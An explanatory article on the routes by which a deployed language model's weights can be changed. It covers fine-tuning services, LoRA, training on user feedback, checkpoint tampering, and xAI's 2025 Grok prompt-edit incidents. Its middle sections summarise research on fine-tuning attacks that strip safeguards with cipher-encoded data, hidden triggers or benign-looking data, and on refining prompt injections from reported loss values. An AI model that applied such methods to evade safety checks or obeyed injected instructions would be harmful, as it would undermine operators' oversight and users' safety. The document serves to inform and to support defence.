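# Can outsiders change a deployed language model's weights? Routes to modification and the controls that separate inference from training

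## What model weights are and why a request does not change them

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Current models have billions of them. The code around the weights is short by comparison, and many models share nearly the same code, so changing the weights amounts to changing the model.

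Training computes changes to a model's weights and writes them. Inference runs the model on an input to get an output, and it reads the weights without writing them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, in practice as one or more ordinary files. The operator, the organisation that runs the model's servers, loads a checkpoint into the servers' memory. A deployed model is a checkpoint that has been loaded this way and is answering requests.

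Using a chatbot does not normally change its weights, though many daily users think it learns from them as they go. What normally keeps the weights fixed also determines which kinds of tampering are possible.

### Inference and training as computations

Write W for the weights, x for the input text and f for the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that make up the model. Inference is then

y = f(x; W)

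where y is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The server picks a token from the list, usually with some randomness, appends it to x and runs f again. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 such passes, all through the same W. The randomness also explains why the same question can get two different answers within a minute, with no change to the model in between.

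A training step begins with the same computation and then carries on. It compares y with the text that should have come next and boils the comparison down to one number, the loss L, which is high when the model gave the right continuation a low probability. Working backwards through f, it finds for every weight how steeply L would rise if that weight rose a little. These slopes together are the gradient, ∇L. The step ends by moving each weight a short way against its slope:

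W' = W − η∇L

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far the weights move, and W' replaces W.

A model with a single weight shows the difference between inference and training. Let f multiply its input by w, with w = 2. An input of 3 gives 6 every time. Now suppose a trainer wants 9 and uses the squared error as the loss. The loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, and with a learning rate of η = 0.01 the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18. The next input of 3 gives 6.54. That update required a number that the program treats as a target and an instruction to store 2.18 in place of 2. A chat request supplies neither, so the model processes a user's message "no, the answer is 9" only as more input.

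### Why a serving process cannot ordinarily take a training step

An inference server loads weights into the memory of accelerators (specialised processors, mostly GPUs) and answers requests. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source examples. An inference server does not compute gradients. The backward pass in training also needs intermediate results from every layer of the model, but the server discards most of these as soon as the next layer has used them.

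It has no optimiser state either. In practice, training usually uses Adam rather than the bare formula above. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of its gradients and a running average v of their squares. It takes steps of roughly ηm/√v, so weights with erratic gradients change in smaller steps. Without this state, Adam would have to restart both averages from zero.

All of this takes up memory, and the amounts are easy to work out. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into the memory of many accelerators, set out an accounting that researchers still use: *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts the same figures item by item. They assume mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights for applying the updates. The second copy is there because of rounding. Near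 the value 1, standard 16-bit numbers lie about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 gives back exactly 1. For a model of 70 billion weights the sums are:

| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | Total | Used in inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | yes |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | no |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB | no |
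| Adam's average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB | no |
| Adam's average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB | no |
| All of the above | 16 | 1,120 GB | |

Serving this model therefore takes about 140 GB for the weights, which fit on two 80 GB accelerators. Training it takes about 1.1 TB, or fourteen such accelerators, before counting intermediate results. *ZeRO* describes the same gap for a smaller model, GPT-2. Its 1.5 billion weights fit in 3 GB, but the standard tools of 2019 could not train it on a single 32 GB accelerator.

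Memory is only a practical obstacle, though, and some training methods need less of it. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares ordinary training with methods that skip the backward pass. These methods change the weights slightly, run inference, and estimate the gradient from the resulting change in loss. In the paper's comparison, training a model of 13 billion weights takes 239 GB with ordinary Adam and 74 GB with a 16-bit version of Adam that skips the backward pass. The paper also notes that operators serve most modern models at 16-bit precision. An operator with spare accelerators could run such a method alongside a live service, and in research systems that use test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it answers.

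A stronger reason that a request does not change the weights is that the inference server runs no instruction that overwrites them while handling it. The memory is usually writable, since the server wrote the weights there when it started, so the protection depends on what the code does and who can make it do something else. An attacker who can run their own code on the server, or alter the files it loads, can compute the new weights W' anywhere and copy them in, without needing gradients or a terabyte of memory on the victim's machines.

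### One request, from the gateway to the reply

Handling an ordinary request writes a good deal of data, but none of it to the weights. Suppose a company has built an HR assistant on OpenAI's programming interface (API), and an employee asks it how long parental leave lasts. The request arrives at an API gateway, which checks the company's key, enforces its usage limits and passes the request on. At about this point, the operator starts a log entry.

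The software then assembles the prompt, which contains much more than the question. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the full input consists of a hidden system message from OpenAI, definitions of the tools the model may call, the developer's instructions, and the conversation so far with any tool results. The HR assistant has also searched the staff handbook, which the company keeps in a vector store (an index that finds passages by meaning), and pasted in the two most relevant passages as text. If the product has a memory feature, it also adds saved notes about the user as text.

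A router then picks a machine. OpenAI chooses partly by current load and partly by a hash of the request's opening tokens. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. Requests that begin with the same tokens therefore tend to go to the same machine, where the results of processing those tokens earlier may still be stored.

That earlier work is stored in the key-value cache. As the model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to refer back to the token later. Keeping them saves the server from rereading the whole prompt for every new token of the reply. A prefix cache keeps them after the reply has ended, for the next request with the same opening. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of vLLM's design notes, describes a server that divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens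 and sets up all the blocks when it starts. The server labels each full block with a hash of the block's tokens and everything before them. When a new request arrives, the server looks up the request's opening blocks by label and skips the computation for those it finds. When no request is using a block, the block joins a queue of free blocks with its contents intact. The server discards those contents only when the block reaches the head of the queue and another request needs the space.

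The label also identifies any adapter, a small set of extra weights applied on top of an unchanged base model. This is necessary because the same text gives different keys and values when run through different weights. The server computes the cache from the weights and the text, and nothing in the cache changes the weights.

One request can still affect another through a cache fault. Before version 0.11, vLLM did not guarantee that different cache blocks would get different labels. If two blocks had shared a label, one customer's request could in principle have used the stored state from another's. This would have caused a wrong answer or a leak, and the problem would have ended when the block was removed.

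Once the prompt is in the cache, the server generates the reply token by token, reading the weights on each pass and adding to the cache. The reply goes back through the gateway, and the operator completes the log entry. Retention periods for these records vary by product. The periods below come from the caching guide, OpenAI's documentation of its API data controls, OpenAI's FAQ on ChatGPT's memory, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

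| Record | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Key-value cache of a running request | Until the reply ends, unless a prefix cache keeps it |
| Prefix cache, vLLM | Until another request needs the block |
| Prefix cache, OpenAI | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours (the customer chooses) for GPT-5.6 and later; for older models, 5 to 10 idle minutes or up to 24 hours |
| Prefix cache, Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
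| Abuse-monitoring logs, OpenAI | Up to 30 days, longer where the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Stored replies in the Responses API, OpenAI | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversation objects, uploaded files and vector stores, OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |
| Saved memories in ChatGPT, OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, with logs of the deleted items for up to 30 days more |

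The handbook stays in the vector store until the company removes it. The passages copied into the prompt are used for one request and afterwards remain only in any logs or caches from that request.

### Why a model can seem to have learned

Within one conversation, the model can use earlier turns because the application sends them again with each new message. A user who says at the start that she prefers metric units gets them an hour later because her sentence is still part of the input x. If the conversation grows so long that the application cuts or summarises its beginning, her preference may be lost.

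Memory features do the same job across conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings in ChatGPT. One lets the product use details that the user has explicitly asked it to remember, such as a name or a diet, and the other lets it draw on past chats without keeping every detail. Both add information from stored records to the model's input. The deletion instructions in OpenAI's memory answers show this. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and to remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from the saved memories, the memory summary, the chats (including archived ones), the library files and any connected apps. A person can find and erase these records one at a time, which nobody can do with a fact stored in the model's weights, because it has no separate entry there.

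A user can test where a model's new information is stored by telling it something it could not otherwise know, then asking about it from a different account. If only the first account gets the right answer, the information is in that account's records. If every account gets it, the system prompt, a document or web source the model searches, or the checkpoint has changed, since accounts share these. Conversations can affect the checkpoint's weights through later training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models when the user has left the relevant setting on. Any effect then appears in a later version of the model, for all users at once.

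### When behaviour changes and the weights do not

A deployed model's behavior can change suddenly without any training. The most common cause is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. Changing a setting can also have this effect. In OpenAI's API, for example, changing the reasoning effort setting can rewrite part of the hidden system message. An operator may also send some requests to a smaller or newer model under the same product name.

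The operator can also replace the served checkpoint. OpenAI lists models under dated names such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 and under looser ones such as gpt-5.1-chat-latest, and a name of the looser kind can point to new weights from one day to the next. Users then do get different numbers, but by way of a file swap: a training run elsewhere produced the new checkpoint, and the old one still exists unaltered. (An outsider who suspects a silent swap needs special tests to detect it.)

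The events around Grok in 2025 show how easily people confuse these causes. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users on the social network X. In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which they could read, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

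In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one user who had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another who wanted a baseball player's salary history. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the response bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed the bot to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI added that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised further checks on employees' edits, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, where it keeps a public repository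 of them.

The July episode, in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", had a different origin, and xAI did not describe the change behind it as unauthorised. In the statement carried by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the episode to an update of code upstream of the bot on the night of July 7. The update was live for 16 hours and brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI as saying, "This is independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok."

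By xAI's account, the weights did not change in any of the three cases. That same month, the company distinguished between editing the prompt and changing the model when it responded to another fault, in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI edited the prompt and said it was still working on "a fix to the underlying model". An operator can edit a prompt in minutes, but changing the weights generally takes a training run and a new checkpoint.

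The evidence for these accounts varies. For February it is good, because outsiders read the offending line in the prompt before xAI explained it. For May there is only xAI's word, and VentureBeat noted that the company gave no detail of what had changed or how the edit got past review. For July, the programmer Simon Willison found that the sentence about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so the public repository was not a full record of what Grok was running. The prompt explanation still fits, since a stray instruction is enough to cause such behaviour and removing it is enough to stop it. But nothing xAI published would let an outsider confirm that the weights stayed the same.

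The episodes also show that someone who wants to change what a chatbot says to millions of people may not need to change its weights. Editing the prompt is quicker, though it is also easier to catch because a reviewer can read a prompt but can't read 70 billion weights.

### Who counts as an outside party

An outside party is anyone the operator has not authorised to change the deployed model. There are several kinds, and they start from very different positions.

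A user sends and receives text. A customer has a contract and an API key, and can typically also upload files, choose settings and perhaps order a fine-tuned copy, which is a copy of the model trained further on the customer's own data. The customer is allowed to change that copy but not the base model that everyone else uses. A tenant is one of several customers who share the same hardware or service. Tenants matter when they can run their own programs on a machine whose memory also holds somebody else's model. An intruder has entered the operator's systems without permission, through a software flaw or with stolen credentials. A supplier provides something the operator chooses to install, such as a base checkpoint, a software library or the hardware, and so may be able to plant a change without breaking in.

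The xAI employee who skipped a step in February was an insider and so belongs to none of these groups. Insiders are still relevant because an intruder who steals an employee's credentials can do whatever that employee can do, including pushing a change to production without review if the employee is able to.

### Reading, writing, and how long a change lasts

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who can read data, from integrity, which means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. Weight theft is a failure of confidentiality. The thief can do what he likes with his copy, but the original model goes on answering exactly as before. The same holds when a developer gives the weights away. xAI has openly published an early model, Grok-1, and anyone may retrain a downloaded copy without affecting the weights on xAI's servers. The caches described above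 can also leak information without changing the weights. If one customer can tell from response times that a certain text is already in the prefix cache, he has learned that somebody sent it. vLLM lets operators add a secret value to the block labels to prevent this.

Write access to a model's weights is separate from read access. Someone may be able to replace a checkpoint file without having seen its contents, or to download the file without being able to replace it. Having both helps an attacker, who can take time to work out from the weights which changes would have the desired effect, and then needs only one opportunity to install them.

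How long a change lasts depends on which copy of the weights it reaches. A running server uses the copy in accelerator memory, which it loaded from a checkpoint in storage. A change to the copy in memory affects the requests that server handles and disappears when the server restarts or reloads its weights. Large services run many copies of a model side by side, so most users might never reach the altered one. Checking the files in storage would not reveal the change, because those files are intact. For a while, the server could combine the altered weights with keys and values computed from the earlier ones, which would still be in its prefix cache.

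An alteration to the saved checkpoint, by contrast, affects a server only when it loads the file, which happens when the server restarts or the operator adds capacity. Servers that are already running keep using the unaltered copy. Restarting does not remove the change, because the server loads the altered file again. The change persists until someone restores a clean copy, if one exists and the backups were not made from the altered file.

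Since requests alone do not write to the weights, an outside party who wants to change them needs one of these routes:

- a fine-tuning service, which trains a copy or an adapter on data the customer supplies;
- data that the operator collects and later trains on, including users' conversations and feedback;
- control endpoints (network addresses on an inference server that change the server's state instead of returning model output) and software flaws that let an intruder run code there;
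- a swapped or altered checkpoint file, anywhere between the developer and the server's memory;
- physical faults that flip bits in the memory where the weights sit.

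## Fine-tuning services: how customers change a copy

A fine-tuning service is the only one of these routes that operators sell. The customer can greatly influence how its copy of the model behaves but never has direct access to the weights.

### A hosted job, step by step

Suppose the company with the HR assistant wants replies in its house style. Its staff write sample questions with good answers in a text file, one exchange per line, and upload the file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to its hosted service, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The company fully controls what goes into the file.

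On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, software checks a customer's training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training begins. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, if the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and charges nothing. Customers cannot change the severity thresholds, and content filters they have configured elsewhere do not affect them.

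To start the training, the customer names a base model, the uploaded file and a training method. The base can also be a copy that the customer tuned earlier. The customer can also choose a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data (epochs) and a multiplier on the learning rate. Training, which applies the update W' = W − η∇L, then runs on the provider's machines for minutes or hours. A job can be tiny; an example in OpenAI's guide trained on 1,700 tokens in total.

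OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a variant for reasoning models in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The platform samples several responses to each prompt, uses the grader to give each one a numeric score, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The customer sets the standard that guides the weight changes, but the platform still computes and applies them.

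The provider then tests the finished copy. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including harassment, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a copy that fails too many examples in any one of them. Azure simulates a conversation with the copy and records only whether it can be deployed.

A copy that passes gets a private identifier. OpenAI's identifiers begin with "ft:" and the name of the base model. The customer puts the identifier in its requests where an ordinary model's name would go. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint after each epoch and keeps the last three, which the customer can call in the same way. Each job produces a new identifier, so training does not overwrite the customer's earlier copies. Someone who stole the HR company's API key could order a harmful copy, but the assistant would keep calling the old one until somebody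 changed the identifier in its code.

From then on the provider serves the copy from its own infrastructure. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, notes that this makes the provider solely responsible for safety. A malicious customer must use the same interface as everyone else. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), which studies an attack on OpenAI's service, assumes the attacker has no access to the weights, the training infrastructure or the internal safety mechanisms.

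### LoRA

A provider could store a complete new set of weights for every customer, but for a large model this is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains only an adapter and leaves the base weights alone. A model's weights are mostly arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The number r is called the rank, and keeping it small reduces the number of weights to train. Training changes only A and B. B usually starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the copy initially behaves exactly like the base model.

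A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67.1 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 8,192 × 16 entries each, or 262,144 together, which is 0.39% of the full matrix. The resulting change is less flexible, because every column of BA has to be a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, while an unrestricted change could alter each entry independently. It is still often enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task. It is also enough to weaken a model's refusals, and *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for safeguards under tampering, counts LoRA among the methods that have made such modifications accessible.

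Training an adapter also takes much less memory. If the 0.39% held across a model of 70 billion weights, the adapter would have about 273 million weights. Not counting intermediate results, training it with Adam at 16 bytes a weight would take 4.4 GB plus 140 GB for the frozen base, while full training would take 1,120 GB. The finished adapter would take up about 0.55 GB.

### Many customers on one base model

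LoRA also lets a server run many customers' copies at once. The formula for an input x can be rearranged:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The server computes Wx with the shared base weights, computes the small correction B(Ax) separately, and adds the two, so it never has to build the changed matrix W'. If requests from a law firm and a game studio arrive together, the server multiplies both inputs by W in one operation, then adds each customer's correction to that customer's result. It does this at each layer that has an adapter, and W does not change. On the figures above, a hundred customers need 140 GB for the base weights and 55 GB for their adapters, compared with 14,000 GB for a hundred complete copies.

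A provider can also add BA to W once and store the sum as a full checkpoint, which avoids the extra multiplication but uses far more memory. The two arrangements look the same to the customer. In its guide, OpenAI refers to "a full model checkpoint" after each epoch but doesn't say how it stores the checkpoint.

When customers share a base model, the service's software must keep them separate. If a request names an adapter, the service has to check that the caller's organisation owns it, because having an identifier doesn't prove ownership, as it can appear in logs or published code. The server must apply each adapter's correction to the right request in the batch. Its prefix cache must keep entries from different adapters separate, as vLLM does with labels. A customer's training job must not write to the base weights or to another customer's adapter.

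A mix-up in the batch or the cache spoils single answers, while a write to the shared base would reach every customer on that server until it reloaded its weights. (Some inference servers can load new adapters while running, which creates a separate risk if outsiders can reach that function, and an adapter file from a stranger may have a hidden behaviour trained into it.)

### What the large providers offer

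OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which much of the research on misuse has targeted. According to OpenAI's deprecation notices, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a tuned copy in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

Existing copies keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. The retirement date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is January 14, 2027, about a week after the last training jobs. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a model's shutdown. OpenAI's notice does not include a reason for the withdrawal, so calling it a safety measure would be a guess. As of June 2026, the models open to supervised fine-tuning included GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, which were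 released in April 2025.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models separately, through Azure. In 2025 it offered training and test hosting for the whole GPT-4.1 series from more than 25 regions. At its Ignite conference that year, it added four models with public weights: Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic and Google have also offered fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites both companies' services from 2024.

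### How customers have weakened a model's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This training changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so further training can undo its effect.

A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarises a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues of how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. With 10 examples and less than $0.20 of training on OpenAI's public service, the researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to go along with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech. Safety also fell somewhat when they tuned models on harmless datasets in common use, so a customer like the HR company could weaken its copy's safeguards without meaning to.

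Screening the data looks like the obvious answer, and in 2024 Halawi and colleagues set out to defeat it. They worked on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, their method got past four layers of defence:

- screening of the training data;
- safety examples mixed into the training;
- tests of the finished copy;
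- classifiers that checked its output in use.

The harmful examples were written in an encoding that the copy learned during training, so the filters did not flag them. Ordinary test questions did not reveal the problem because the finished copy misbehaved only when prompted in that encoding.

Later attacks needed less and less material that a filter could catch. Murphy and colleagues combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, inputs written to get around a model's refusals. The survey reports near-perfect harmfulness scores for nearly all the models they tested, after training on an otherwise ordinary dataset with a very small share of harmful data. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* sets stricter requirements for an attack, which must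 cost little and use data with no harmful prompts, harmful answers or hidden encoding. At the paper's GPT-4o price of $25 per million training tokens, a 30,000-token job costs 75 cents.

### How the providers' checks have fared

Egler and colleagues give the most detailed numbers on detection. They used published attacks to make eight harmful copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, and confirmed that each attack worked. Each example in the harmful datasets looked innocent on its own, so basic content moderation caught none of them. The researchers also made five benign copies, including one tuned on Kashmiri and one on protein data. An auditing agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with tools, then investigated each copy 20 times and scored its risk from 0 to 10.

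The agent could read the training data, question both the tuned copy and the original, and run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests. In some set-ups it could also adapt the benchmark to an attack it suspected, for example by adding a trigger phrase it had noticed in the data. The table shows how often audits of harmful copies raised an alarm, depending on how many false alarms about benign copies the provider will accept.

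| Tools the agent had | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

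The low figures for the standard benchmark are directly relevant to the providers' own tests, which also examine a finished copy without knowing what its owner trained it to respond to. In one example from the paper, a copy of GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 4% of the unmodified benchmark and to 57% once the agent added the trigger. The agent could also learn a cipher from the training data, use it to write to the copy, and decode the reply.

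The best result, 56.2% detection, depends on allowing a single false alarm. Each of the five benign copies had 20 audits, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one alarm in 100 audits. If no false alarms are allowed, detection with the full set of tools falls to 6.2%, while the result for the set-up with the adapted benchmark hardly changes. Some of the alarms about benign copies were partly right, because harmless training had slightly weakened the safeguards. The false-alarm rate matters a good deal to a provider, because at 1% it would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 honest customers who submit jobs.

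Honest customers already complain about the safety checks on fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the service had rejected a dataset as unsafe, even though it had accepted the same dataset for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer fine-tuned a model twice on the same dataset with the same settings, and the first copy passed the safety evaluations but the second failed. A reply attributed this to a fault that OpenAI had since fixed.

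Two complaints are not enough to show how often this happens, but the difficulty behind them is real. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned checkpoints from two base models and found that safety scores shifted with small variations, such as a different random seed or another epoch of training. A copy that scores close to a fixed pass mark therefore passes or fails partly by luck.

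These tests leave out one advantage of a hosted service. The provider handles every request to the copy, so it can watch how the customer uses the copy and switch it off.

### Whose weights change

The researchers in these studies changed only their own copies. Anyone who called GPT-4o by its ordinary name still got the unchanged weights. Only the customer and the users of whatever the customer builds on a tuned copy encounter its behaviour. The uploaded examples should not enter the base model later either, since Microsoft states that it does not use customer data to train shared models.

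Keeping a customer's changes in a private copy does not prevent misuse. Stanford HAI argued in its brief that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model's risks much closer to those of an open one. This is a fair point about misuse, since somebody who wants help with malware needs only a private copy that will provide it. The argument does not apply to integrity, because the attacker has no way to make other customers use that copy.

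One kind of attack through these services threatens users of the ordinary model without changing its weights. The 2026 survey describes a technique called Fun-tuning, in which the attacker uses the loss values that a service reports during training to refine prompt injections, pieces of text that get a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The attack had a high success rate in tests on Google's Gemini models, and the injections carried over from one model to another.

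### Altering a downloaded model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the checkpoint, so anyone with the hardware can train a copy, with no screening and no test to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from such models than from closed ones. It adds that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

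Some developers try to make a model resistant before release, so that harmful training fails or ruins the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six such defences on four models by letting the attack run for longer. Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference in the end, and every defended model's harmfulness score was within 0.013 of the undefended model's. In most cases, the defences only delayed the attack. They cannot enforce more than a delay, because the attacker decides how long to train and the developer is no longer involved.

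Most people who retrain open models have ordinary reasons. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer models from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence, a permissive licence with an added condition. As Moonshot first wrote it for Kimi K2, the condition required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

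Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company modified Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for any one token. Cursor chose it after comparing base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted the company's own code. Cursor first continued the model's training on a large body of mostly code, then had it work through programming tasks in a replica of the editor and rewarded good solutions. In this second stage, Cursor updated all the weights rather than training a LoRA adapter, which would have left the base weights unchanged.

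Composer 2.5 starts from the same checkpoint, and Cursor says its own additional training accounted for 85% of the compute that went into the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Cursor followed the earlier recipe but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 61.7% for Composer 2.

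When reports spread in March that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and explained that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The training left Moonshot's own weights unchanged. It produced a separate model, which Cursor operates and continues to change, partly in response to what its users do in the editor.

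## How user data and feedback reach later versions of the weights

Cursor trains its Composer model on what users do in the editor, so people with no access to its servers still have some effect on the next version. They supply data but never write to the weights themselves. The operator trains on that data and releases the resulting checkpoint to everyone. Anybody who can use such a product, or publish a web page that ends up in a training set, can try to influence a model this way. They have little control over the outcome, but a change that gets through reaches every user and lasts until a later checkpoint removes it.

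### From a rating to a new checkpoint

Suppose a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up. The operator stores the conversation with the rating. It may also record less deliberate signals, such as whether a programmer kept a suggested edit.

Consent settings then determine whether the operator may train on the conversation. They let users keep their chats out of training, but they don't stop someone who wants to influence the model, because that person leaves the setting on.

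Next, the operator filters the data. It can remove personal details, spam and conversations that look hostile. Filters work best against crude attempts to manipulate the training data, such as one account sending the same odd prompt 500 times, and worst against examples that look innocent individually.

The operator can use what remains in two ways. It can add the text to a training set, so that the model learns to produce similar text, or it can use the ratings as a reward, so that responses like those users preferred become more likely. Ratings are scarce, so operators often train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. An attacker can write text that is used in the first method, but in the second can only rate responses that the model wrote.

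The update is a gradient step of the kind described earlier, averaged over a large batch. Operators usually combine the user reward with other rewards, such as one for safety, and add a penalty for moving far from the previous model. This reduces the influence of any single rating.

Finally, the operator evaluates the new checkpoint and deploys it if it passes. Evaluation can catch the effects of data that the filters missed, because it examines the trained model rather than the data. But it detects only the problems it tests for, so a programming test will probably catch a checkpoint that has become worse at programming. A checkpoint with a hidden trigger can still pass, as harmful fine-tuned copies have.

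### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Most providers go through these stages every few months, but Cursor does so several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and that handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

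0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion below that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To turn rewards into a change in the weights, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

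∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action, R is the reward, and J is the average reward that Cursor wants to raise. E is an average over the model's actions on users' requests. The user's keystroke determines R. Accepting a suggestion pushes the weights towards making the same suggestion in similar code, and rejecting it pushes them the other way, a third as strongly.

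The formula works only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is updating. After each step, the old data comes from an outdated model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect new reactions from users. For Tab, that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts them into rewards. It uses these rewards to update all the weights, then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint. The process takes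 about five hours.

In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. The first two are small, so it is hard to judge how much they mean.

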